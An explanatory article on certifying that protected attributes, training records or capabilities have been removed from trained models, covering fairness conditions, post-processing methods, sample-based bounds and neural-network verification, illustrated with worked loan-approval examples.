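# Certified removal of attribute influence and capabilities from trained models

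## What it means to certify that something has been removed

A certificate of removal is a proved statement that something specific no longer affects a trained machine-learning model in a stated sense. It may concern a characteristic such as sex, one customer's records, or a dangerous skill. Such certificates appear in research on algorithmic fairness, privacy and AI safety. Each comes with conditions, and a certificate can be correct under them but useless to the person who relies on it.

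Suppose a bank uses a classifier to decide on consumer loans. The classifier is a program fitted to past loans that takes an application (income, debts, occupation and so on) and returns "approve" or "deny". The bank must not let sex affect the decision, which makes sex a protected attribute. The obvious remedy is to delete the sex column from the data and retrain the classifier.

The remedy fails because of proxies, which are permitted inputs that correlate with the protected attribute. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) gives the example of a bank that deletes gender from its data but keeps relationship status, whose possible values include "husband" and "wife". Most proxies are less obvious. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) lists ZIP codes, surnames and occupations, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) adds combinations of features,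 such as a person's browsing history. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls such proxies "redundant encodings".

In *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026), models that predicted gender from the other columns of a credit dataset reached an AUC of up to 0.65. Given one random woman and one random man, such a model ranks the pair correctly about 65% of the time, against 50% by chance. Age was the strongest signal, followed by marital status, but the credit limit and a bill amount, the two most influential predictors of credit risk, also carried gender information. An AUC of 0.65 is modest, but it is an average, and Sharma points out that averages hide pockets of stronger leakage. A feature may reveal nothing about most applicants and identify a few with certainty, and a flexible classifier can split on those values.

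### Three things one may want to remove

The bank wants to remove the influence of an attribute. A former customer who withdraws her consent wants to remove the influence of her training records. The records to delete form the forget set, and the rest form the retain set. The natural standard for this removal is a retrained reference, a model trained from the start without the forget set. A third target is a capability, meaning something a model can be brought to do by prompting or by modest further training. Removing capabilities matters mainly for general models such as language models, whose developers may want them to be unable to help build a weapon.

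Removing one target tells us little about whether the others have been removed. Deleting one woman's file leaves the classifier's dependence on sex roughly unchanged, and equalizing approval rates for men and women leaves every training record's influence in place. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) gives the example of a developer who must "unlearn" mathematical reasoning traces that it had no right to train its model on. If the model refuses the questions in that dataset, it may seem to have unlearned the traces but still keep the general skill in mathematics that they gave it. Under the retrained-reference standard, the developer has to remove that skill only if a model trained without the traces would lack it.

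Developers can attempt any of the three by post-processing, which means changing a trained model, its internal representations or its outputs without retraining it from scratch. A representation is the vector of numbers that a model computes from an input before producing its output. Moving the bank's cut-off score is a light form of post-processing, and fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new examples, is a heavier one.

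### Four conditions on the bank's decisions

"The decision does not depend on sex" can mean several things. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for loans, and 800 of the men and 600 of the women would repay.

| Condition | What it requires | In the bank's numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical independence | A quantity, such as a credit score, has the same distribution for men and women | Women are 50% of applicants and 50% of every score band |
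| Demographic parity | Equal approval rates | 700 of 1,000 men and 700 of 1,000 women get loans |
| Equalized odds | Equal approval rates among those who would repay, and equal rates among those who would default | Loans go to 90% of repayers (720 men, 540 women) and 10% of defaulters (20 men, 40 women) |
| Individual fairness | The same decision for any two applications that differ only in sex | Two applicants earn $40,000, owe $5,000 and match on every other entry; both get loans or neither does |

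Demographic parity requires the yes-or-no decision to be statistically independent of the attribute. Requiring the underlying score to be independent of it is a stronger condition. Men and women could pass the cut-off at equal rates even if the passing women scored just above it and the passing men scored well above it. Raising the cut-off slightly would then break parity.

The conditions conflict. In the equalized-odds row, 740 men and 580 women get loans, which violates demographic parity. A flawless predictor would also violate it, by approving 800 men and 600 women, and Hardt and colleagues consider this a serious flaw in demographic parity. They also repeat an older objection, that a bank can meet the parity condition by choosing qualified men and picking women carelessly, as long as the percentages match. Their own method reaches equalized odds by post-processing, with a separate and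 sometimes randomized cut-off for each group. The bank therefore needs to know each applicant's sex, and two applicants who differ only in sex can get different answers, so a model can meet equalized odds while sex still directly affects its decisions.

Individual fairness in the strict form above has the opposite weakness, because a classifier without a sex column satisfies it automatically. A bank could therefore hold a valid certificate of individual fairness for a classifier that turns down everyone whose relationship status is "wife". *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) calls the same condition "unawareness" and gives an example in which it leaves men, women and the bank all worse off. In that example, the same feature value signals different odds of repayment for men and women, so a classifier that doesn't use sex cannot tell good borrowers from bad.

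The original proposal, in *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), was broader. It starts from a distance d(x, y) that measures how different two people are for the purpose at hand, and requires that their chances of each outcome differ by no more than that distance. If two applicants are 0.05 apart and one has an 80% chance of a loan, the other must have at least a 75% chance. This would block the rule against wives, provided that whoever sets the distance treats a wife and a husband with the same finances as similar. Dwork and colleagues concede that justifying such a distance is among the hardest parts of their scheme.

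For a US lender, the choice among these conditions is partly a legal one. Discrimination law has distinguished disparate treatment, the use of a protected attribute or a proxy to make decisions, from disparate impact, a neutral-looking process with unequal results. Roughly, individual fairness corresponds to avoiding disparate treatment and demographic parity to avoiding disparate impact. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, removed the "effects test" from its lending rules and declared that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act creates no disparate-impact liability, according to its *12 CFR Part 1002* page. The new rule still covers proxies, but only those that a lender designs or applies with the intention of favouring or disfavouring people on a protected ground, according to the comment quoted in the National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises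 ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. These changes may not last, since the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn them in October 2026, as Rouzer (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs.

### The five parts of a certificate

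A complete certificate of removal has to specify:

1. what its author claims to have removed;
2. the standard of comparison, that is, what a model without it would look like;
3. who might still detect the thing or use it, and with what tools;
4. the inputs or the population covered;
5. the allowed error, or the probability that the guarantee fails.

The bank might certify that it has removed the influence of sex on its decisions (part 1), in the sense that it approves men and women at equal rates (part 2), for an observer who sees only the decisions (part 3). The certificate would cover the population from which the bank drew this year's applicants (part 4) and state that the approval rates differ by at most two percentage points, with a 5% chance that this bound is wrong (part 5). This is useful, but an applicant couldn't use it to find out whether her own result would have differed had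 she been a man.

Part 1 is easy for a column in a table but hard for a capability. Yoon and colleagues ask whether "forget bomb-making" covers only step-by-step instructions or also the chemistry behind them. This is a policy decision, so it can't be settled with a dataset.

The standard of comparison varies most between fields. In fairness research, it is usually one of the four conditions above. For training records, it is a model retrained without the record. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) requires that nobody can reliably distinguish the treated model from the retrained one. For capabilities, there may be no agreed standard.

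Readers most easily overlook part 3. In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) imagined an auditor named Bob who tries to guess the protected attribute from the permitted inputs. If he cannot, the decisions are fair "with respect to Bob", though a more skilled auditor might succeed. The same qualification applies to *LEACE* (2023), a method that edits a representation so that no linear predictor, one that only adds up weighted inputs, can predict the attribute better than a constant guess. This condition, called linear guardedness, is weaker than statistical independence, and a nonlinear predictor may still recover the attribute, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) warns.

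A certificate should also specify which data it covers. In practice, LEACE estimates its edit from a sample, so its guarantee holds on that sample but not necessarily on new data. Guarantees about a population also differ from guarantees about every input, since a model can have equal approval rates across groups in a pool of a million applicants and still treat a dozen of them very unfairly.

The error in part 5 often consists of two small numbers, ε and δ. In the definition Guo and colleagues use, ε limits how far the probability of any result may differ between the treated model and the reference. With ε = 0.1, a result can be at most about 11% more likely under one than under the other. δ allows for a small probability that this limit fails.

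### Removal and suppression

A model may retain knowledge or a capability that it no longer shows. A change that has this effect is called suppression. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) use "removal" for training data and "suppression" for outputs, and argue that doing one does not accomplish the other.

An output filter suppresses information without removing it. A filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to recognize Spiderman, so the system as a whole still contains the information its operator wanted removed. Conversely, deleting records may not prevent a model from producing what they contained. A developer may delete every training record that contains a certain phone number and retrain from scratch, but the new model can still produce the number because it has learned what phone numbers look like. Bogen and colleagues describe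 a more troubling case in which one person's records are gone, but a user supplies her address and demographics in a prompt and the model infers her health from the records of similar people. Her records have been completely removed, but she would be unlikely to consider the removal a success.

Researchers often cannot tell from outputs alone whether a capability is absent or only suppressed, so they run recovery tests, in which they train the modified model a little further and measure how readily the ability returns. Yoon and colleagues cite work in which a small amount of fine-tuning, or just storing the model's weights at lower precision, brought back information that had seemed forgotten. They recommend running the same test on the retrained reference, since any model can learn a subject if trained on it. Similarly, the bank's approval rates may be equal while its classifier's representation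 still encodes sex, which products later built on the classifier could use.

### Proofs and passed tests

Most claims of removal rest on tests. Someone modifies the model, tries a few hundred or a few thousand inputs, finds no trace of the unwanted behaviour and releases it. Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026) show in *Certified Mechanistic Edits* that such tests can miss behaviour that remains. They built a tiny network with two inputs and disabled the part responsible for a skill. The skill was absent at all 40,401 points of a test grid and on 300 random inputs. They then ran a solver, a program that either finds an input violating a claim or proves that none exists. The solver found an input where the skill survived, in a band 0.0006 wide that the grid had missed because its points were 0.002 apart.

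They prove more generally that no finite, deterministic test that looks only at inputs and outputs can certify removal over a whole region. Any finite set of test points leaves gaps, and three artificial neurons are enough to make a "tent", a function that is zero at every tested point and rises above zero inside one gap. Adding the tent to a properly edited network restores the skill in an arbitrarily thin sliver of the input space without changing any test result. Choosing each test based on earlier answers does not help.

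The network in that demonstration was deliberately constructed, but ordinary training can produce the same result. Uddin and colleagues searched 80 trained models for each number of inputs from two to five. They found no such hidden remnants in models with two or three inputs, and three cases in models with four or five. The surviving regions made up less than 1.5 millionths of the input space. Ordinary users would almost never enter an input from these regions, but an attacker might search for one.

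Random testing, which their theorem does not cover, can support a weaker kind of certificate. If 300 independent random inputs all pass, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of inputs from the same source would fail. This is a proved statement about the population of inputs, with a stated error, but it does not guarantee that every input will pass, and it no longer holds if the source changes.

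A proof about a model may not hold for the file that the bank installs, because proofs usually treat the model's parameters as exact numbers and computers round them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning*, found that over a series of deletions the rounded model can drift too far from the retrained reference, even when it solves its stored equations exactly. They propose that a developer fix the reference, the measure of distance and the tolerance in advance, then prove the bound for the actual file before releasing it. Uddin and colleagues proved the main claims about their small network with a margin of a billionth, which is enough to cover rounding because rounding could shift the network's outputs by only about a ten-trillionth.

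## Proofs about a classifier's decisions across a population

A population certificate bounds a quantity measured across a specified population, such as the difference between men's and women's approval rates. The proof uses only probabilities, so it doesn't require knowing how the classifier works internally. An auditor can prove such a bound from the data before anyone has trained a classifier.

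### Certifying a data set

Feldman and colleagues take this route with an auditor, Bob, who never sees the algorithm that makes the decisions. If he predicts sex badly enough from the permitted inputs, no classifier that uses those inputs can break the four-fifths rule. Under this rule, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission advocated for hiring, a selection process has disparate impact if the disadvantaged group's acceptance rate is 80% or less of the other group's.

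The proof turns any offending classifier into a predictor of sex. Suppose a bank approves a fraction b of women and violates the rule. It must then approve at least b/0.8 = 1.25b of men. Bob can guess sex from the decision alone, by answering "man" for everyone who gets a loan and "woman" for everyone who doesn't. He is wrong about the women who get loans, a fraction b of all women, and about the men who don't, at most 1 − 1.25b of all men. The average of the two error rates is his balanced error rate, which gives both groups equal weight whatever their sizes. It is at most

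½ × (b + 1 − 1.25b) = 1/2 − b/8.

If the bank approves 40% of women, it violates the rule only if it approves at least 50% of men. Bob's balanced error is then at most 0.45, compared with 0.5 for a coin flip. So if every possible predictor of sex has a balanced error above 0.45, no classifier that approves 40% or more of women can violate the rule on that data. This includes classifiers not yet built, whatever outcome they predict.

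If Bob succeeds, he has shown only that a discriminatory classifier is consistent with the data. The bank's actual classifier may not discriminate.

The test is very demanding when b is small. At b = 0.04, the threshold is 0.495, and hardly any real data set hides sex that well. Feldman and colleagues point out that a company under investigation could exploit this by interviewing many applicants from the protected group and then not hiring them, which lowers b and makes discrimination harder to detect.

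A larger gap is that the theorem covers every possible predictor, so applying it requires the one with the lowest balanced error. Minimizing balanced error exactly is computationally intractable even for simple linear predictors, so Feldman and colleagues train a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, on an easier approximation of the problem. The resulting predictor may have a higher balanced error than the best one.

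Feldman and colleagues applied the test to 118 firefighters' promotion exams from the Supreme Court case Ricci v. DeStefano, 1,000 German credit files, and the 48,842 records of Adult, a widely used data set for predicting whether someone earns over $50,000. They used the original and 20 altered versions of each data set, with three kinds of classifier. Data that passed the test almost never led to a violation. The few exceptions lay very close to the threshold, and the researchers attribute them to error in the measured value of b.

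### Repairing the data quantile by quantile

The altered versions came from a repair procedure for data that fail the test. The procedure matches quantiles one feature at a time. Feldman and colleagues illustrate it with invented SAT scores, with a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 100 for women, and a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 50 for men. The repair replaces each score with the midpoint between the two groups' scores at the same rank. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's mean, so both receive 625.

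After the repair, scores have the same distribution in both groups, with a mean of 475 and a standard deviation of 75, so nobody can infer sex from them. The order within each group stays the same, so an employer can still pick the stronger candidates. Texas does something similar when it admits the top ten percent of every high school class to the University of Texas, because this ranks students within their schools, and school correlates with race. An employer unwilling to make a full repair can move scores only part of the way. A half repair would give the woman 687.5 and the man 562.5, and leave some information about sex in the data.

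The proof covers a single feature, and features that reveal nothing separately may reveal sex together. Suppose half of men have high income and high debts, and the other half have low income and low debts. Half of women have high income and low debts, and the other half have low income and high debts. Income and debts then each have the same distribution for both sexes, so the repair changes nothing, but the two features together identify every person's sex. LEACE, which blocks only linear predictors, would also leave these data unchanged, because men and women have the same average income and average debts.

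### Changing decisions by lottery

A bank that already has a classifier can adjust its decisions without changing the data. Hardt and colleagues do this with a rule that uses only the classifier's decision and the applicant's sex. When both are binary, four probabilities define the rule: the chance of final approval for a man the classifier approved, a man it denied, a woman it approved and a woman it denied. Solving a linear program, a routine kind of optimization problem, gives the probabilities that meet the fairness condition with the lowest expected loss.

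Hardt and colleagues aim for equalized odds and reject demographic parity, but the same four probabilities can also produce parity. Suppose the classifier approves 60% of men and 40% of women, and the bank wants to approve 50% of each. The bank withdraws a random one in six of the men's approvals, which lowers the men's rate to 50%. It also approves a random one in six of the 60% of women who were denied, which raises the women's rate to 50%. The approval rates are now equal in the population, regardless of how the classifier reached its decisions.

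If the original decisions were flawless, the bank now makes a mistake about 10% of men and 10% of women. If the two groups are the same size, no rule with equal approval rates has a lower overall error, but any common rate from 40% to 60% can match it. The bank could reach 60% by leaving the men alone and approving a third of the women it had denied, or 40% by leaving the women alone and withdrawing a third of the men's approvals. A certificate of parity is equally valid at all of these rates. If a defaulted loan costs the bank several times as much as a lost good customer, its cheapest option is to cut the men's rate to 40% and approve no additional women.

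Hardt and colleagues estimated what different fairness conditions would cost a lender, using 301,536 US credit scores from 2003 and four racial groups. Their hypothetical lender makes money only on people with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. It profits most when it sets a separate cut-off for each group with no fairness condition.

| Condition | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One cut-off for all groups | 99.3% |
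| Equal approval rates among people who would not default | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Equalized odds is expensive for the lender because the scores predict default less accurately for some groups than for others, and the lender's decisions can be no more accurate for any group than they are for the group with the least accurate predictions.

Withdrawing approvals at random is wasteful if the bank has more than a yes or no for each applicant. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (2017) showed that corrections of this kind can be far worse than the best fair classifier, and concluded that developers have to build fairness into training. Alabdulmohsin and Lucic (2021), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Debiasing Trained Machine Learning Models*, reply that this result applies to post-processing that uses only binary decisions. A bank with a score for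 each applicant can withdraw the approvals nearest to the cut-off, where mistakes do the least harm. Xian and Zhao (2024), in *Optimal Group Fair Classifiers from Linear Post-Processing*, also cite an empirical study by Cruz and Hardt which suggests that cases where post-processing does far worse are rare in real data.

Some randomness may be unavoidable even with a perfect score. Alabdulmohsin and Lucic give an example that can be restated as 120 loan applicants. Thirty men and 30 women are certain to default, 20 men are certain to repay, and 40 women have an even chance of repaying. The bank should approve the 20 men, who are 40% of the men. To match that rate, it has to approve 28 of the 70 women. But the 40 women with an even chance have the same score, so a fixed cut-off approves either all of them or none. The best fair rule gives each of them a 70% chance of a loan. Two women with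 identical applications can therefore get different decisions, and Xian and Zhao acknowledge that people may find this unacceptable in areas such as criminal justice. In those areas, a decision-maker can avoid randomizing by accepting approximate parity.

### The least accuracy that parity can cost

A fair classifier may be less accurate than the original because the method is flawed or because some loss is unavoidable. *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing* (Xian, Yin and Zhao, 2022) calculates the unavoidable loss using optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible.

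Their starting point is the ideal score, meaning the true probability that an applicant repays, given the application and the applicant's sex. Approving someone with an 80% chance is a mistake 20% of the time, and denying them is a mistake 80% of the time. One can picture each decision as moving the applicant along a line, from 0.8 either up to 1 (approve) or down to 0 (deny). The distance moved equals the probability of a mistake. For a given approval rate q, the cheapest way to move a whole group is to approve its highest scores, and the average distance D is then the lowest error rate possible for that group. It remains to choose the common rate:

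lowest error under parity = minimum over q of [share of men × D(men, q) + share of women × D(women, q)].

Xian and colleagues prove a general version for any number of groups and outcomes, which also covers approximate parity.

Suppose there are as many men as women, with the following chances of repaying:

| Chance of repaying | Share of men | Share of women | Most accurate decision | Most accurate decision under parity |
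|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 40% | Approve | Approve |
| 60% | 10% | 0% | Approve | Deny |
| 40% | 0% | 10% | Deny | Approve |
| 10% | 40% | 50% | Deny | Deny |

Without a fairness condition, the bank approves 60% of men and 40% of women and makes mistakes in 13% of cases. The best rule under parity approves 50% of each and makes mistakes in 15%. The one-in-six lottery would also approve 50% of each, but it would make mistakes in 20% of cases because it takes loans away from many men with a 90% chance of repaying and gives them to many women with a 10% chance. The only optimal common rate here is 50%, because any other rate would make the bank misjudge some of the clear cases.

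To reach parity in the last column, the bank turns away men with a 60% chance of repaying and lends to women with a 40% chance, so it fails individual fairness.

Parity does not reduce accuracy if the ideal scores have the same distribution in both groups. Equal repayment rates do not guarantee this, as Xian and colleagues show with an example that can be restated for loans. A third of men are certain to repay and the rest are certain to default, while every woman has a one-in-three chance of repaying. Both groups repay at the same rate, but the bank knows much more about the men. Its most accurate rule approves a third of the men and no women, with an error rate of 16.7%. Parity requires it to approve a third of the women by lottery, which raises the error rate to 22.2%.

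No real bank has the ideal score, so its classifier may not be optimal. The parity guarantee still holds, because the method sets the approval rates directly and can do so for any score whose distribution in each group is known. For yes-or-no decisions, Xian and colleagues' bound implies that the extra error is at most twice the average difference between the bank's score and the true probability. If the score is off by three percentage points on average, the error rate is at most six points higher than that of the best fair classifier.

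They tested the method on four data sets, including ACSIncome, a successor to Adult with about 1.6 million records, and a collection of biographies from which the classifier predicts people's occupations. They trained a model on one part of the data, adjusted it on a second and measured the results on a third. With plenty of data, the measured gap was almost exactly the one they had requested. A larger gap remained with five racial groups and five income bands, which they suspect was mainly due to a lack of data. Their theory predicts this, since the error in the guarantee shrinks with the square root of the number of people in the smallest group.

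The same idea works for numerical outputs such as credit limits. *Differentially Private Post-Processing for Fair Regression* (2024) describes three steps: estimate the distribution of the model's outputs in each group, find a common distribution close to all of them, and move each group's outputs onto it while changing them as little as possible. This is essentially Feldman and colleagues' quantile repair, applied to the output instead of the inputs. It makes the whole score independent of sex, so approval rates are equal at any cut-off the bank later chooses. *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (2025) adds that practitioners can concentrate on improving ordinary regression models, because post-processing a model with the best worst-case accuracy produces one with the best worst-case accuracy among fair models.

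### When the bank doesn't know the applicant's sex

The methods above require each applicant's sex at the moment of decision, which privacy rules may prevent. *Post-Hoc Bias Scoring is Optimal for Fair Classification* (Chen, Klochkov and Liu, 2023) describes a method that requires this information only in the training data. The method uses these data to estimate how likely each new applicant is to be a man or a woman. It then gives each decision a "bias score", equal to the amount by which reversing the decision would narrow the gap, divided by the classifier's confidence in the decision.

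Suppose that half of all applicants are men, that men have the higher approval rate, and that one approved applicant has an 80% chance of being a man. Reversing this approval has an effect of 0.8/0.5 − 0.2/0.5 = 1.2 on the gap in approval rates. If the applicant has a 60% chance of repaying, the confidence is 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2 and the bias score is 1.2/0.2 = 6. If the chance is 90%, the confidence is 0.8 and the bias score is 1.5. For demographic parity, Chen and colleagues prove that the most accurate rule reverses the decisions with the highest bias scores until the gap is small enough. The 60% applicant therefore loses the loan well before the 90% applicant does. Applicants who are probably women and whom the bank narrowly denied gain loans.

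Their proof assumes that the estimated probabilities are the true ones. Xian and Zhao, whose method also handles more than two outcomes, calculate the effect of errors in these estimates. If the estimated probability of being a woman is off by three percentage points on average, and the groups are equally large, the true gap in approval rates can exceed the permitted gap by up to six points. Such errors can invalidate the certificate, whereas errors in the repayment score only reduce accuracy.

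Xian and Zhao prove that the estimates only need to be calibrated, not precise for each person. Among all applicants with the same estimated chance of being a woman and the same repayment score, the actual share of women has to match the estimate. The extra gap then disappears, apart from sampling error. They tested the method on Adult, ACSIncome, the biographies and COMPAS, a set of 5,278 records for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Calibrated estimates also achieved higher levels of fairness in these tests.

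With these methods, the bank deliberately infers sex from permitted inputs and lets the inference affect the decision. A US lender would have to consider whether those inputs then count as proxies applied with the intention of favouring one sex, which the CFPB's revised rule still covers.

### Averaging over both values of the attribute

A much simpler method also works without the applicant's sex. *CAFP* (Arévalo and Oliva, 2026) runs the classifier twice on every application, once with sex entered as "man" and once as "woman", and averages the two scores. An application that scores 0.70 as a man's and 0.60 as a woman's gets 0.65. If f(x,a) is the classifier's score for an applicant with attribute a and other features x, the new score is ½[f(x,0) + f(x,1)].

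The sex entry now has no effect on the score, so the method guarantees the strict form of individual fairness. Arévalo and Oliva also prove that each score changes by exactly half the difference between its two versions, so a classifier with little direct dependence on sex hardly changes.

There is also a proof of demographic parity, but it assumes that the other features are statistically independent of the attribute. This rules out proxies, which are the reason deleting the sex column fails. For example, a classifier could ignore the sex entry and approve everyone whose relationship status is "husband" and nobody whose status is "wife". Running it with each value of the sex entry gives the same answer, so averaging the two results changes nothing, and the gap in approval rates between married men and married women remains 100 percentage points.

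The same example refutes another of their theorems, which bounds the gap in equalized odds after averaging. Under the theorem, the gap is at most half the average change in the score when one flips the sex entry. In the example, flipping the entry never changes the score, so the bound is zero, but every husband who would repay gets a loan and no wife who would repay does. The proof goes wrong in its last step, which replaces a comparison of men with women under the same sex entry with a comparison of the same person under different entries. Neither quantity limits the other. The error matters because Arévalo and Oliva recommend computing the bound as a practical certificate.

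Averaging can even create a gap between men and women. Let x be 1 for husbands and 0 for wives, let a be 1 for men and 0 for women, and let the classifier's score be 0.5 + 0.2(x − a). The two terms cancel, so everyone scores 0.5. After averaging over a, the score is 0.4 + 0.2x, so husbands get 0.6 and wives get 0.4. The gap appears because the original classifier used a to offset x, which is a proxy for sex, and averaging removes that offset.

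The experimental results are consistent with this. Arévalo and Oliva applied the method to three kinds of classifier on three data sets. The table gives the gap between groups in the rate of positive predictions, in percentage points, before and after averaging.

| Data set and attribute | Logistic regression | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 18.7 → 11.6 | 19.3 → 18.4 | 18.5 → 16.5 |
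| COMPAS, race | 23.6 → 16.3 | 18.3 → 13.4 | 18.2 → 14.1 |
| German Credit, age | 10.7 → 5.1 | 6.0 → 4.3 | 7.0 → 4.1 |

The averaged classifiers do not use the attribute entry, so the remaining gap, which is between 47% and 95% of the original, must come through other features. Accuracy fell by at most 0.63 percentage points. Another technique, which reverses borderline decisions in favour of the disadvantaged group, cut the gap for logistic regression on Adult to 4.6 points but lowered accuracy from 84.6% to 78.4%.

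Population statistics may be unable to show whether the remaining dependence is objectionable. Hardt and colleagues demonstrate this with two constructed situations. In one, the most accurate score combines a relevant feature, such as a driving record, with a pure marker of group membership, such as a great-great-grandfather's profession. In the other, the most accurate score is simply the applicant's wealth, which predicts repayment directly but differs between groups. They choose the numbers so that the outcome, the group, the most accurate score and the best score under equalized odds have the same joint distribution in both situations. An auditor who sees only those four quantities must therefore reach the same verdict on a score that profiles people by ancestry and on one that measures wealth. Hardt and colleagues conclude that meeting their own condition does not conclusively prove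 fairness.

### From a sample to the population

All these proofs refer to true rates in a population, but the bank can only measure rates in a sample. Suppose it tests the classifier on 1,000 men and 1,000 women whose data was not used to build it or adjust its decisions, and finds equal approval rates. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of independent observations, limits how far the true rates are likely to be from the measured ones. For one group of n people, the probability that the measured rate is off by t or more is at most 2e^(−2nt²).

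The bank needs both measured rates to be close to the true ones. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of them is off by t or more is at most the sum of the two probabilities, or 4e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to 0.05 with n = 1,000 gives t ≈ 0.047. With 95% confidence, each true rate is within about 4.7 percentage points of the measured one, and the true gap is at most the measured gap plus about 9.4 points.

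A bound of 9.4 points is loose. If the bank measured an approval rate of 40% in both groups, the true rates could be 35.3% and 44.7%. The lower rate would then be only 79% of the higher, so a measured gap of zero would not rule out a violation of the four-fifths rule. To certify a gap of at most two points this way, the bank would need about 22,000 people in each group. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the difference between the two rates reduces the bound for 1,000 people per group to about 6.1 points. Both calculations require the people in the sample to be independent draws from the population the bank will serve, so a change in who applies can void the certificate.

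The gap must be measured on people who weren't used to choose the bank's cut-offs. If the bank chose its cut-offs to equalize approval rates in a sample, the gap in that sample is zero by design and is little evidence about the gap in the population. A valid bound from that sample has to cover every rule the bank might have chosen. Alabdulmohsin and Lucic prove such a bound for their method, but it is far weaker than one from fresh people. With two groups and 2,000 people in total, it allows a gap of about 80 points at 95% confidence. With a million people, it allows about 4.7 points.

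A held-out sample also gives a weaker guarantee each time the bank uses it to choose between classifiers. If the bank tries 20 and keeps the one with the smallest measured gap, the union bound has to cover all 40 measured rates, two per classifier. With 1,000 people per group, a measured gap of zero then certifies only that the true gap is at most about 12 points, instead of 9.4.

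## Proofs that hold for every input in a region

A certificate of individual fairness guarantees that changing the protected attribute never changes the decision for any input in a stated region, so a single exception makes it false. If a bank's model has such a certificate for sex, a rejected woman whose application is in that region can be sure the bank would also have rejected her as a man. Equal approval rates for men and women would not establish this.

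A local certificate covers one applicant's neighbourhood, meaning her application with every possible value of the protected attribute and, in relaxed versions, with small changes to other entries. A global certificate covers every application the form allows. If only sex varies and it has two values, the bank can check a neighbourhood by running the classifier twice. The bank needs a proof for a global certificate, or for a neighbourhood with infinitely many members, such as one where income may vary by up to $100.

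### Computing a range for every neuron

Interval bound propagation produces such proofs for neural networks with little computation. It starts with a range for each of the network's input values and computes a range for each neuron, layer by layer, that contains every value the neuron can take for inputs in the region. A typical neuron computes a weighted sum and replaces a negative result with zero (ReLU). The lowest possible sum combines the lowest value of every input that has a positive weight with the highest value of every input that has a negative weight. The highest possible sum uses the opposite values. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) uses the technique to train image classifiers that resist small changes to the pixels, and reports that it takes about as much computation as two ordinary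 runs of the network.

Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate it with a tiny network. Its input x₁ is the protected attribute and runs from 0 to 8, as an age band might. Its input x₂ is a permitted one. The network computes

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + 6x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ − 6x₂), y = 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂

and, in the bank's terms, approves the applicant if y is at least 0.

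An applicant at (4, 0) has h₁ = h₂ = 4 and an output of 0.2, so she gets the loan. Her neighbourhood contains every point with x₁ between 0 and 8 and x₂ between −1 and 1. At (8, 1) the output is −0.6, a denial. It is also −0.6 at (8, 0), where only the protected attribute has changed. Interval bound propagation gives these ranges for the neighbourhood:

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
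| x₁ + 6x₂ | 0 − 6 = −6 | 8 + 6 = 14 |
| x₁ − 6x₂ | 0 − 6 = −6 | 8 + 6 = 14 |
| h₁ and h₂ | 0 | 14 |
| y | 1 − 1.4 − 1.4 = −1.8 | 1 |

The true range of y is −0.6 to 1. An output of −1.8 would require h₁ = h₂ = 14, but h₁ reaches 14 only when x₂ is 1, and h₂ only when x₂ is −1. The calculation misses this because it treats the two neurons as independent. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues, 2024) shows that this "wrapping effect" makes the bounds far too wide even in networks without ReLU. Here, the two sums in the table always add to 2x₁, which lies between 0 and 16, but adding their ranges gives −12 to 28.

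The computed range may be too wide, but it always contains the true range. If the computed range lies entirely on one side of zero, the true range does too, so the decision is the same for every input in the region. If the computed range includes both approvals and denials, we can't tell from it whether the decision is constant.

### Checking a finished network

One remedy for wide ranges is to split the region into smaller parts and try again. *FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) does this over the whole input space. For each part, it computes one output range for women and one for men. If both ranges lie on the same side of the cut-off, every woman in that part gets the same decision as her male counterpart. Otherwise it splits the part along an influential input. In the paper's example, a hiring network takes an interview score from 1 to 5, sex, and zero to five years of experience,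 which makes 30 pairs of a woman and a matching man. The ranges computed over all 30 pairs together are inconclusive. Splitting by score certifies the 12 pairs with a score of 4 or 5, and splitting again certifies the six with a score of 3, so 60% of the pairs are certified.

An earlier tool, *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022), gave exact answers but was much slower. It encodes two copies of the network, gives them applications that differ only in the protected attribute, and uses a solver to look for a case where the copies disagree. Each ReLU neuron can be on or off, so n neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. *Fairify* reduces this number by splitting the input space into parts and deleting the neurons that are always off in each part. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) also searches with two copies, but it can prove fairness only if it searches every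 possible path, and there are usually too many.

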